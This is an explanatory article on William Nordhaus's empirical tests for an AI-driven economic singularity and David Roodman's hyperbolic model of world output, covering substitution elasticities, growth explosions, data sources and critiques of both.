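# Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity and Roodman's model of world output

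## The two papers and the economics needed to read them

An economic singularity is a hypothetical event in which advances in computing, especially artificial intelligence, set off a sharp, self-reinforcing acceleration of economic growth. The idea came from computer scientists and futurists, and for a long time economists wrote little about it. Two studies have since tried to test it against data. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, looked for early signs in US economic data and found that, on recent trends, no singularity would arrive before about 2100. David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy, fitted an equation to estimates of gross world product (GWP, the value of everything the world produces in a year) going back to 10,000 BCE. In this equation, world output goes to infinity, with a median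 date of 2047.

The two dates mark different events, and Nordhaus and Roodman reason from different kinds of evidence. A few economic terms are enough to understand both differences.

### What prompted the papers, and their versions

Computing had become cheaper at an extraordinary pace, and writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil projected the trend forward to machines that match and then surpass the human brain. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, remarked that the standard discussion among computer scientists contained no explicit economic analysis, so he set out to supply some. He offered a growth model in which a singularity can occur and tests for whether one is under way. He said he was writing neither for nor against the hypothesis, and hoped the tests would allow a "running scoreboard" of whether the economy was stagnating, growing steadily or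 accelerating.

That paper appeared in September 2015 as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation. Two later versions kept its title. The first, a revised draft in January 2017, Nordhaus (2017), narrowed the central claim. In 2015 Nordhaus held that a singularity could come either from what consumers buy or from how firms produce. By 2017 he held that shifts in consumer spending could raise growth a good deal, but that only production could make it rise without limit. The second, Nordhaus (2021), is the final article, published in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. In its opening pages, which a blog reposted as *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), he describes his conclusion as tentative and offers the tests as a source of early warning. Some of the article's evidence is older than its publication date suggests. For example, its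 series on the cost of computing stops at 2014, as it does in the 2017 draft.

Roodman came to the question through Open Philanthropy, which was deciding how to divide its money among causes as different as farm animal welfare and AI safety, and so had to ask how large the stakes of the coming century might be. He has a degree in mathematics and had spent twenty years at two research institutes, according to *David Roodman*, a staff profile from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. Open Philanthropy's staff had noticed that over many millennia the human economy has tended to grow faster the larger it became. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) explains in plain language what he found when he looked into that pattern, and *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) is the technical version. Both are dated 15 June 2020.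 The text of the technical version also appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, so a citation dated 2026 still refers to estimates from 2020, based on data that end in 2019.

### Production, returns to scale and productivity

Economists describe what an economy can make with a production function, a rule that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Imagine a workshop whose rule is to multiply the number of machines by the number of workers and take the square root. Four machines and nine workers make √36 = 6 units. Doubling both inputs, to eight machines and eighteen workers, doubles output to √144 = 12. Economists call this constant returns to scale. Trammell and Korinek (2020) give the usual case for assuming it in their survey of growth models, *Economic growth under transformative AI*. A doubled earth, with all its labour and capital, would presumably produce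 twice as much. Doubling only the machines raises the workshop's output to just 8.5 units or so, because there are no extra workers to run them.

Technology multiplies what the other inputs produce. If the workshop learns a method that doubles what its machines and workers can make, its output rises from 12 units to 24. Unlike a drill, an idea can be used by many people at once, and this difference matters a great deal for Roodman. So when technology doubles along with all the other inputs, output quadruples, which means that the inputs taken together now show increasing returns to scale.

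Roodman uses an example to show how reinvestment affects such an economy. The economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (skills and education) and technology, and produces one unit of output per year. Over each generation, every input gains as many units as the economy was producing per year when that generation began.

- If technology stays fixed and only the other inputs grow, output runs 1, 2, 4, 8. It doubles every generation.
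- If technology grows as well, output runs 1, 4, 36, 1,764. It multiplies by 4, then by 9, then by 49.

The savings habits are the same in both cases. All the acceleration comes from letting output feed back into technology.

Economists cannot count technology, so they estimate it using the capital share, the part of national income that does not go to labour. An economy that earns $100 and pays $65 of it to workers has a capital share of 35%. In a competitive market, the share also indicates how strongly output responds to capital. With a share of one third, 3% more capital yields about 1% more output. Nordhaus relies on this equivalence because the response itself is not observable, and says that it holds only under competitive conditions.

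Suppose output grows 3% in a year when capital grows 3% and labour 1.5%. With shares of one third and two thirds, capital accounts for one percentage point of growth and labour for another. The remaining point is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), which Nordhaus also calls multifactor productivity. TFP is a residual, so it includes any mistakes in measuring the inputs or the output, as well as the technical progress that most people take it to mean.

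Improving machines are one source of such mistakes. If ten new computers each do the work of two old ones, there are ten machines, but they are equivalent to twenty old ones. Economists call capital measured in this second way effective capital. The adjustment matters most for information capital, Nordhaus's term for the computers, software and related equipment and intellectual property that firms use in production.

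### How readily one input replaces another

The elasticity of substitution measures how much buyers switch between goods when relative prices change. With an elasticity of 2, a 1% fall in the price of computing relative to labour leads firms to use about 2% more computing relative to labour. Economists call substitution elastic when the elasticity is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1. As computing becomes cheaper relative to labour, its share of spending rises if substitution is elastic and falls if it is inelastic. For example, suppose a firm spends half its budget on computing and half on labour, and the relative price of computing then halves ten times.

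| Elasticity of substitution | Computing's share of the budget after one halving | After ten halvings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 3% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 99.9% |

In the inelastic case, the firm ends up with about 32 times as much computing for each hour of labour. But the price of computing has fallen about a thousandfold, so nearly the whole budget now goes on labour, and even cheaper computing would hardly change how much the firm can make. In the elastic case, labour almost disappears from the budget, and the firm's output comes to depend on computing, the input that is improving fastest. The workshop's square-root rule is the borderline case, with an elasticity of exactly 1, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas production function. The workshop's capital share stays at one half however many machines it buys.

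The same arithmetic applies to a household's shopping. Trammell and Korinek's example of an inelastic good is food, which took a larger share of people's spending when it was scarce. Factory goods and handmade goods, by contrast, replace each other easily, so people spent a larger share of their income on factory goods as they became plentiful. Nordhaus's analysis depends on which of these two patterns information technology follows, because until we know that, we can't infer anything about the growth of the whole economy from fast progress in computing.

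### Three growth paths

In economics, exponential growth means growth at a constant percentage rate, although in everyday speech "exponential" means something like "faster and faster". An economy growing 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. Standard models assume that rich countries grow exponentially, with some reason, since Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for 150 years.

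Acceleration means that the percentage growth rate itself rises. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two kinds, which they call Type I and Type II growth explosions. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date. The difference is easier to see in doubling times.

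Suppose an economy's first doubling takes 20 years, the next 10, the next 6⅔, the next 5, and so on, with the hundredth taking a fifth of a year. Ten doublings then take about 59 years and a hundred take about 104. Growth keeps accelerating, but the total time also increases without limit, so the economy's size is finite on every date. This is a Type I explosion, and a growth rate that itself grows exponentially produces roughly this pattern in the long run. Now suppose instead that every doubling takes half as long as the one before: 20 years, 10, 5, 2½, and so on. Ten doublings take just under 40 years, and so does any larger number. By year 40 the economy has doubled infinitely many times. This is a Type II explosion, also called hyperbolic growth.

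Aghion and colleagues give an example of how each type could arise. Type I results if machines take over every task in making goods while technology keeps improving at a steady rate. Type II can result if machines also take over the production of ideas, so that ideas speed up the search for further ideas more than proportionally.

According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a true singularity requires growth to compound infinitely many times within a finite period, so the steps must shrink towards zero or growth must be continuous. Roodman's sequence of 1, 4, 36 and 1,764 fails that condition because each step takes a full generation. The sequence accelerates, but it remains finite after any number of generations. His fitted equation reaches infinity because it treats innovation as continuous and spreading across the world with no delay. Roodman points out that real innovations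 take time to adopt and that such lags rule out infinite output, though not an enormous rise in output.

Nordhaus's singularity is a Type I explosion in Trammell and Korinek's classification. Output on such a path never reaches infinity on a particular date, so he dates the singularity from when growth passes 20% a year. Roodman's explosion is Type II, and output in his model reaches infinity at a median date of 2047. Growth on that path would have passed 20% a year some time earlier, so the two results are even further apart than 2047 and 2100 suggest.

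Later writers sometimes conflate the two types of singularity. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy whose output becomes unbounded in finite time, but likens the result to Nordhaus's "supply-side singularity", in which output always stays finite. Futurists also differ in which type they predict. Aghion and colleagues read the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge as predicting Type II and Kurzweil, who gives a date around 2045, as predicting Type I.

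Nobody in this literature expects output to become infinite. Trammell and Korinek note that basic physics rules out both Type II and exponential growth that continues for ever. They do take seriously the possibility that an economy could follow one of these curves for a while, until land, energy or some other limit slows its growth.

### Inside and outside views

Roodman frames his technical paper with two terms from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Taking an inside view means reasoning from the specifics of a case, as when a homeowner planning a new kitchen lists the jobs and adds up the days. Taking an outside view means reasoning from historical base rates, such as how long other people's kitchens took. Kahneman and Tversky found that forecasts improve when people supplement the inside view with the outside view.

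In the inside view that Roodman sketches, trends in population and output per person suggest that world economic growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth slows from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. US output per person has grown about 1.7% a year since 1820. Countries that have grown faster seem to have been catching up, and that kind of growth ends, as it did in Japan. The outside view is based instead on how the growth rate has changed in the past as the economy became larger. It has risen markedly at least twice, in the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and hardly anyone predicted either rise.

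Roodman claims only that the tension between the outside and inside views is instructive, not that the outside view should win. Calling his exercise a base rate is also problematic, because there are many kitchens to compare but only one world economy. He gets his base rates by dividing a single history into intervals and assuming that the same process produced them all. If the last two centuries follow different rules from the hundred centuries before them, the older intervals are a poor guide to the next one.

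Nordhaus's method is an inside view, though he does not use the term. He names a mechanism, the replacement of labour by information capital, and looks for signs of it in recent US data. Roodman set out to challenge a different inside view, which extrapolates steady growth. Nordhaus's model allows growth to explode, and he uses the data to test whether an explosion has begun.

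## Nordhaus's growth model and his tests

Nordhaus's model of production has two inputs, labour and information capital. He counts every other input as labour, so "labour" means whatever grows slowly. He assumes it grows at a constant rate, n. The economy makes a single good. People consume most of it and turn a fixed fraction, s, into more information capital. All technical progress improves the quality of that capital, at a constant rate, h.

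### How better computers can make growth accelerate

Call the quantity of information capital K and its quality A, so that effective capital is A × K. Each year K grows by sY, where Y is output (leaving wear and tear aside). If β is the capital share, the growth equation in the 2017 draft by Nordhaus comes to this:

growth of Y = β × (h + sY/K) + (1 − β) × n

The first bracket is the growth of effective capital, with h coming from better machines and sY/K from more of them. Output growth is therefore an average of the growth rates of effective capital and labour, weighted by the capital share. Because effective capital grows much faster than labour, output growth depends on how the capital share changes as the gap widens, which is determined by the elasticity of substitution.

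With an elasticity below 1, the capital share falls towards zero. However fast computers improve, output growth falls to n, the growth rate of labour, and growth in output per head falls towards zero.

With an elasticity of exactly 1, the capital share stays constant and the economy settles into steady growth at n + hβ/(1 − β). If the share is one third, h is 10% and the labour force is constant, output grows 5% a year.

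With an elasticity above 1, the capital share rises towards 1 and output becomes proportional to effective capital. Growth is then h + sY/K. Output per unit of capital, Y/K, rises at rate h because each machine makes more every year. The economy invests a fixed fraction of output, s, in more machines, so sY/K also rises at rate h. If h is 10% and sY/K has reached 10%, output grows 20% a year. sY/K then doubles about every seven years, so growth is 30% after seven years, 50% after fourteen and 90% after twenty-one.

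Trammell and Korinek separate the effect of an elasticity above 1 from the effect of improvements in the quality of capital. If the elasticity rises above 1 but quality stays fixed, the growth rate may step up, but it then stays constant. It keeps rising only if quality also keeps improving, even at a constant pace. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on the 2015 draft, that growth therefore accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus knew of models in which output feeds back into research and speeds up innovation. He set them aside because measured productivity growth had not accelerated and because they assume that research does not run into diminishing returns.

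Folding everything else into labour is a strong assumption, because it means that computing can replace land, energy and minerals as readily as it replaces workers. In the 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek work out what happens if machines replace labour but land keeps a constant 5% of income. Growth then settles at about 20 times the growth rate of TFP instead of rising without limit. In an economy with today's capital share of about a third, the multiple is 1.5. TFP growth of 1% a year would therefore give output growth of 20% a year, which is Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity, but the growth rate would not rise further. Nordhaus responds to the worry about resources by arguing that technology can economise on them as fast as production grows. His example is the energy needed for a computation, which has fallen about ten-trillion-fold since ENIAC, one of the first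 electronic computers, but computation is the most favourable example he could have picked.

### The simulation, and how far the capital share must move

The result surprised Nordhaus, so he ran a simulation to check that it was not a mistake or something possible only millennia from now. He held labour constant, set h at 10% a year and chose an elasticity of 1.25. After about 70 years, growth exceeds 200% a year, the top of his chart's axis.

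Wages also accelerate, and by year 80 they are growing 200% a year. Capital ends up with nearly all of the income, but workers receive a small share of an enormous total. Wages rise because machines in this model are good but imperfect substitutes for labour, so a vast stock of machines still makes an hour of human work more valuable. This result depends on treating all workers as alike. When Nordhaus splits them into skilled and unskilled and lets machines replace the unskilled perfectly, unskilled wages fall along with the price of machines. He compares these workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once and earned a premium until adding machines arrived.

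In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time the capital share passes 80%. Nordhaus uses that 80% share as a marker when he examines real data.

With a constant elasticity σ, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. For capital's share to rise from 40% to 80%, this ratio must rise sixfold, from two thirds to 4. At an elasticity of 1.25 the power is one fifth, so effective capital per worker must rise 7,776-fold (6⁵). At an elasticity of 2 the power is one half, so a 36-fold rise (6²) is enough. The last column below assumes that effective capital per worker grows 12% a year, roughly 10% from quality and 2% from quantity.

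| Elasticity | Rise in effective capital per worker needed | Years at 12% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 363 million-fold | 174 |
| 1.25 | 7,776-fold | 79 |
| 1.5 | 216-fold | 47 |
| 2 | 36-fold | 32 |

In the full model, capital also accumulates faster as output accelerates, which would shorten these times somewhat. Even so, the times depend heavily on the elasticity. They differ by more than a century between elasticities of 1.1 and 1.5, which economists would struggle to tell apart in real data.

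### Do consumers spend more on what gets cheaper?

Nordhaus also tested a weaker mechanism, which works through what people buy. The economist William Baumol had argued that services such as live music hardly become more productive, so their relative cost keeps rising. If people keep buying them, these services absorb a growing share of total spending and pull average growth down. Nordhaus looked for the reverse, in which consumers shift their spending towards the goods whose prices fall fastest, and called it Baumol's growth euphoria.

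Even if households shifted all their spending to computing, this would not produce a singularity, which is why Nordhaus narrowed his claim in 2017. If productivity in computing rose 10% a year, consumption would grow 10% a year and no faster, because households use up what they buy and none of it goes into building more computers.

The shift is also slow. Computers made up about 2.0% of US consumer spending in 2000, and their relative price was falling about 10% a year. With an elasticity of 1.25, their share should have reached 2.6% a decade later, and Nordhaus reports that it reached almost exactly that level. The increase raised consumption growth by 0.06 percentage points a year by the end of the decade.

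For the test, he used official US data going back to 1929 to compare changes in the relative prices of 89 categories of consumption with changes in their shares of spending. Demand was generally inelastic, so the test came out negative. With all periods pooled, a category whose relative price fell 10% lost roughly 2% of its share. He estimates that such shifts have reduced the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1% a year.

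The results for the latest period, 1990 to 2013, are less clear. The relationship reversed, with cheaper goods gaining share, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Results for information technology were also mixed. The relative price of information equipment fell 21% a year between 1990 and 2012 and its share of spending rose, while the price of video equipment fell 11% a year and its share declined. Internet services gained share far faster than information equipment, though their price fell only 5% a year.

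### The six tests of production

The 2015 draft had six production-side tests, each a trend the economy should show if it is approaching a singularity. The US figures here come from the tables and text of the 2017 draft.

| What should happen | What happened in the US | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| The capital share rises | Up 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
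| Capital gets cheaper relative to labour, ever faster | Computers fell fast in price, most other capital slowly | Negative |
| Capital rises relative to output, ever faster | Fell 0.5% a year in 1960–90, 1.2% in 1990–2000 and 0.2% in 2000–12 | Negative |
| Information capital rises as a share of all capital | 4.6% in 1960, 9.1% in 1990, 10.1% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth rises | 1.8% a year in 1960–90, 2.0% in 1990–2000, 1.1% in 2000–13 | Negative |

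Including the demand-side test, five of the seven tests were negative. For the two positive tests, Nordhaus asked how long the trend would take to reach the level associated with a singularity.

Nordhaus gets the date of 2100 by extrapolating the capital share, which was near 40% in 2015 and had to reach 80%. At 0.47 percentage points a year, that rise would take 85 years. He puts the uncertainty at 20 years either way, depending on which years he uses to estimate the trend, but that range looks too narrow. His table shows the share rising by only 0.19 points a year since 1990, and at that rate it would take 210 years to reach 80%.

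Using a straight line here is more reasonable than it might seem. In an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and effective capital per worker growing 12% a year, a capital share of 40% would rise about 0.54 percentage points a year, close to the observed 0.47. An economy on the path to a singularity could therefore look much the same at this stage, so the slow rise in the capital share does not by itself show that the economy is off that path. Productivity is a better test, because at a 40% capital share, the same growth in effective capital would already add nearly 5% a year to output per worker, and US productivity growth has been far lower.

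A more basic problem with the capital-share test is that the model concerns information capital's share of income, while Nordhaus's test uses all income that does not go to labour. That includes the rental value of owner-occupied homes, royalties on minerals, depreciation and the earnings of the self-employed. He acknowledges that housing or mismeasurement may explain a substantial part of the rise. The share could therefore climb for reasons unrelated to computers, and it could also stay flat while computers displaced other kinds of capital. The times in the elasticity table also depend on the starting share. If information capital earned 10% of national income instead of 40%, the ratio of shares would have to rise 36-fold instead of sixfold, and all the times would double.

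Trammell and Korinek describe a case that the test would miss. If machines can replace labour in making machines, but the elasticity of substitution in making consumer goods is exactly 1, the economy could grow very fast with a constant labour share. They reasonably set this aside as an edge case, but it means that a steady share does not strictly rule out rapid growth.

The test based on information capital's share of all capital also has weaknesses. If the trend from 1960 to 2012 continued, the share would reach 80% around 2150, in line with Nordhaus's conclusion that it would take more than a century. The 80% marker refers to a share of income, but he applies it to a share of the capital stock. Much of the growth in information capital's share also came from research and development, which the statistics count as intellectual property even when a drug company does it. Computers and software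 alone were 2.1% of private capital in 2012, and the share of information-processing equipment had fallen since 1990.

The test of capital relative to output is the hardest to defend, because a negative result is only weak evidence against a singularity. As output becomes proportional to effective capital, the ratio of capital to output levels off rather than accelerating. If we count machines without adjusting for quality, the ratio falls, because each machine produces more and more.

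### What the 2017 revision changed

Nordhaus dropped the tests of capital prices and wages in 2017, though he kept the data in an appendix. He added tests of whether the elasticity is above 1 and whether statisticians are missing productivity growth. Again, two of the six results were positive, both weakly. The elasticity test was ambiguous and the other three were negative. The 2021 article kept the same six indicators, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a project that now follows three of them with current data. The article's archive, Nordhaus's *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), contains productivity files dated 2019, but the workbooks for consumer demand and the capital stock date from 2014.

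With the mismeasurement test, Nordhaus responds to a claim by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that official statistics were missing an explosion of productivity produced by Silicon Valley. Businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002. If statisticians underrate the computers that an airline buys, the airline will seem to produce more flights from the same inputs, and the missing progress will appear as productivity growth in air travel. Nordhaus therefore looked at productivity in industries outside information technology between 1987 and 2014, and found no general acceleration. Only computers and electronics stood out, with productivity growth of 7.6% a year, and even there growth slowed after 2000.

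That leaves the technology that consumers buy, about 2.5% of GDP, where missing progress would not show up anywhere else. Nordhaus supposes that the statistics understate its productivity growth by 10% a year, which he considers an upper bound. The 2017 draft gives the error for the whole economy as 0.025% a year, but this is an arithmetic mistake, since 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%. He says that the error "hardly makes a dent" in the productivity slowdown, which is true of 0.025%, but an error of 0.25% would be a quarter of the measured productivity growth of 2000–14. Even the larger error would not support the singularity hypothesis, because growth of 1.25% a year instead of 1.0% is far from explosive, and an error of constant size cannot hide an acceleration.

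### Is the elasticity above 1?

The whole model depends on the assumption that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, and the evidence Nordhaus collected is mixed. Among the earlier studies he reviews, one estimates the elasticity at about 1.25, the value he uses in his simulation, and another finds 0.7 for US manufacturing. His own estimates for US business from 1948 to 2014 are also mixed. The elasticity is 1.08 if he assumes that technical progress favours neither input, and 0.66 if he allows it to favour one of them steadily.

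The two figures differ because a rising capital share has two possible explanations. Firms may be replacing labour easily as capital becomes cheaper, or new technology may favour capital. The data on shares and quantities cannot distinguish between these explanations without a further assumption. In Nordhaus's model, all progress is in capital, so the lower figure seems to be the relevant one, unless the official quality adjustments already count that progress as additional capital.

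For information capital, Nordhaus looked at how each type's share of the capital stock changed as its price fell. Over 1929–2015, the implied elasticity is 1.57 for information-processing equipment and higher still for intellectual property. Since 2000, it has been 0.71 for information-processing equipment, 0.60 for computers and 1.25 for software. These estimates are the closest to the elasticity in the model, which must be above 1 for a singularity, and the recent ones for hardware are below 1.

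Later estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in general are lower. Havranek, Gechert and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and two methodological problems. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, draws on another review that gives a range of 0.45 to 0.87, and therefore treats labour as a bottleneck throughout. Hanson had already objected to Nordhaus's 2015 draft on the grounds that the best estimates of the elasticity were below 1.

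All of these estimates describe past machines. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) notes that a US estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 concerns traditional capital, not AI. The singularity hypothesis is that AI will be a different kind of capital, so a past elasticity below 1 is good evidence that the process had not begun but much weaker evidence that it cannot begin. Trammell and Korinek accept that the elasticity is at most 1 today and treat whether AI will raise it as the central question.

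Some direct evidence comes from AI companies, though it concerns research and not the whole economy. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how readily computing power replaces researchers in developing AI. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, far above the threshold, when computing is measured by its raw amount. But if the measure is the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of the most advanced models, the estimate is indistinguishable from zero, so extra computing without extra researchers would achieve almost nothing.

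## Roodman's model of world output and the arguments for explosive growth built on it

Roodman's equation relates how fast the world economy grows to how large it already is:

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

Y is GWP, s is a constant, and B is the scale effect, the percentage rise in the growth rate for each 1% rise in output. If B is zero, output grows exponentially at the rate s. If B is negative, growth slows as the economy gets larger. If B is positive, growth speeds up and output reaches infinity at a finite date.

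### Why output reaches infinity, and the doomsday of 2026

Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. At Roodman's estimate of B, 0.55, the growth rate rises by a factor of 1.46, so each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before. An economy growing 3% a year would double in 19 years, then in 13, then 9, then 6. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 61 years.

The algebra is simple too. Raise output to the power −B and call the result X, which shrinks as output grows and is zero when output is infinite. The equation makes X fall by the same amount, s × B, every year, and anything that falls by a fixed amount each year must hit zero. Rearranging gives a handy rule:

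years until infinity = 1 ÷ (B × current growth rate)

In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Mora and Amiot fitted this equation to two thousand years of world population data. They reasoned that people affect one another, by competing for resources or by copying each other's inventions, so the size of a population should influence how fast it grows. In their fit, world population reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date Roodman takes to be tongue in cheek.

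That day has now passed. Population stopped following the forecast path within a decade of the forecast. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. The average number of children per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. The equation assumes that a larger and more productive humanity will keep having more surviving children. Roodman favours the economist Oded Galor's explanation for why it didn't. Better technology made skills more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Total output slowed much less than population because income per person kept rising.

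### Shocks, depreciation and the data

Earlier researchers mostly drew the smooth curve through the data. The economist Michael Kremer did use proper statistical methods in 1993, but he treated each random error as a one-off, whereas a real shock changes everything that follows. If a plague delays an invention by a century, it also delays whatever people would have built on that invention. Roodman therefore uses a diffusion model, in which shocks arrive continuously and feed into later growth:

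dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first bracket adds δ to the original equation. δ is a constant rate that, when negative, represents depreciation from worn-out capital and lost knowledge. The term dW is a continuous random walk, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Depreciation can make a small economy shrink while a larger one takes off, and shocks make either outcome possible from any starting point.

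Roodman chose the square root for convenience. It makes X follow a process that financial economists already use, with exact formulas for the probability of every future value. But B then controls the size of the shocks as well as the acceleration, and he concedes that the fitted model may overstate or understate how random history has been. He estimates the four constants by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the recorded history most probable when each observation is predicted from the one before.

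Roodman's series for world output begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total in 1990 dollars, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. The first two of its 36 observations are 5,000 years apart, so a pair of rough guesses covers over 40% of the period. Roodman gives the oldest figures about a third the weight of modern ones. After 1950 he uses one figure per decade, because annual data would mix booms and recessions into the long-run trend.

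### What the fit shows

The preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so it is far from zero. The median explosion year is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The estimated date depends on the data used.

| Data used | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred series, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Same, with the oldest figures cut by nearly two thirds | 0.49 | 2050 |
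| Same, with the oldest figures multiplied by 2.7 | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Series starting in 1 million BCE | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Preferred series, stopped in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Brad De Long's estimates of GWP, stopped in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

The fit that stops in 2000 gives the most reason to doubt the predicted date. It put the explosion in 2031, but the fit through 2019 put it in 2047. The forecast has not done well, since the date moved 16 years later in 19 years, though 19 years is a short test for a model that covers twelve millennia.

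In Roodman's model, the chance that output never explodes, starting from 2019, is about 1 in 10^69. The chance is so small because the equation makes explosion almost certain once output is large. The figure is not a sensible probability for the real world, because it assumes that the equation is correct and will remain so.

Roodman also tested whether the model could have predicted later output from earlier data. He fitted it only to data up to 1700, simulated many paths forward to 1820, and found that actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of those paths. When he repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, output was again above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included part of the industrial revolution. Output in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 was between the 20th and 30th percentiles. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly,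 with no runs of high or low values. So the industrial revolution looks like a break with the past, and recent growth has been slower than the earlier pattern implies.

When Roodman instead fits the whole series and simulates from 10,000 BCE, actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. This close match is partly to be expected, because the simulations use constants chosen to fit the same history.

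### Infinity as a sign of instability

Roodman treats a prediction of infinite output as a sign that the equation has gone beyond the conditions where it works and that something it leaves out has begun to matter, rather than as a forecast. Natural resources are one candidate. In a version of his model with several inputs, resources replenish slowly while production uses them up. The extra resources bring the take-off forward by about a thousand years, but the booming economy then exhausts them and output collapses to zero. He hopes this is unrealistic, partly because the model doesn't let people change their behaviour as resources run out.

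Roodman also shows, more generally, that if output feeds back into every input, including technology and population, steady growth almost never happens, and output either grows explosively or declines. The standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, produces steady growth because it assumes that labour and technology grow at constant rates for reasons outside the model. Roodman concludes that the world economy is probably less stable than the last two centuries suggest. He considers AI the most plausible cause of an upward break from steady growth, but he also takes seriously the possibility of collapse from environmental damage, a pandemic or AI itself.

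### The argument that AI would restore the feedback loop

Roodman's equation includes only total output, without separate terms for people or machines. Tom Davidson, Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, supplied a mechanism for explosive growth in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He wanted to know whether economics gives good grounds for dismissing growth above 30% a year this century.

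Davidson's argument begins with the economy before about 1880. When food was scarce, more output allowed more people to survive. More people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. Capital also grew with output. Davidson calls an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it, and in this period labour, capital and technology were all accumulable. Because technology is one of these inputs, returns to scale are increasing, so growth accelerates.

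Then birth rates fell, and from around 1880 in the richest countries, more output raised incomes instead of population. Capital and technology still grew with output, but in his account they were too weak to sustain acceleration by themselves. Growth in income per person settled at about 2% a year, as more researchers offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

The last premise is that AI could make labour accumulable again. If machines could do everything a worker can do, including research, at lower cost, an economy could use its output to build more of them. This would restore the loop that accelerated growth before 1880, with AI systems in the place of children.

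Trammell and Korinek give a condition for when such a loop is strong enough. Let α be the share of income that goes to inputs that output can buy more of, and suppose research uses these inputs too. Let λ be the percentage by which technological progress speeds up when research effort rises 1%, and β the percentage by which it slows when technology advances 1%, because the easier ideas have gone. In the simplest case, growth explodes if

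λ/β > 1 − α

A 1% improvement in technology raises output, which buys more inputs, which raise output again, until both have risen by 1/(1 − α)%. Research effort rises by the same percentage, which speeds up technological progress by λ/(1 − α)%. But new ideas also become harder to find, which slows progress by β%. If the speed-up is larger than the slowdown, each advance makes the next one come sooner.

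Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that λ/β is about one third for the US economy. At that value, growth explodes only if accumulable inputs earn more than two thirds of income. Capital alone earns about one third, so today's economy does not meet this condition even if machines do all the research. If machines also replace labour in production, nearly everything except land becomes accumulable. With land at 5% of income, accumulable inputs earn about 95%, well above the two-thirds threshold. Land would still cap growth if technology improved at a fixed pace, but here technology also speeds up. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues extended the condition to cover improvements in both hardware and software.

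The argument does not support 2047 as a date. If falling birth rates broke the loop, Roodman's equation stopped applying in the late nineteenth century and will apply again only once AI can replace workers. The equation can't be used to predict when that will be. *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines*, a blog post that derives dates for transformative AI from the model, advises against predicting AI this way. The post still considers the model useful against the claim that such a change would be unprecedented.

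Davidson estimates the probability of explosive growth differently. He sees more than a 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI will arrive in time for explosive growth this century, and more than a one in three chance of explosive growth if it does. Together, these imply more than a 10% chance of explosive growth this century. Without such AI, he expects growth to slow as the number of researchers rises more slowly.

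### Do the ancient data support smooth acceleration?

One objection to the model is that nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE. The table above shows that large changes to the oldest figures move the predicted explosion by only three or four years, which answers part of this objection. Davidson also refitted the model to shorter series, and the probability of explosive growth by 2100 stayed above 50% as long as the data began in 1300 or earlier.

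But a stable date is not by itself good evidence for the mechanism. Growth was plainly slower in the distant past than it is now, and any equation of this form fitted to that fact will predict an explosion. The feedback loop implies more specifically that growth rose gradually throughout, but Davidson accepts that the true growth rate could have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600. Some of the apparent smoothness also comes from Roodman's assumption that income per person moved with population at dates before 1500 that lack an income estimate. His series therefore has average income falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death.

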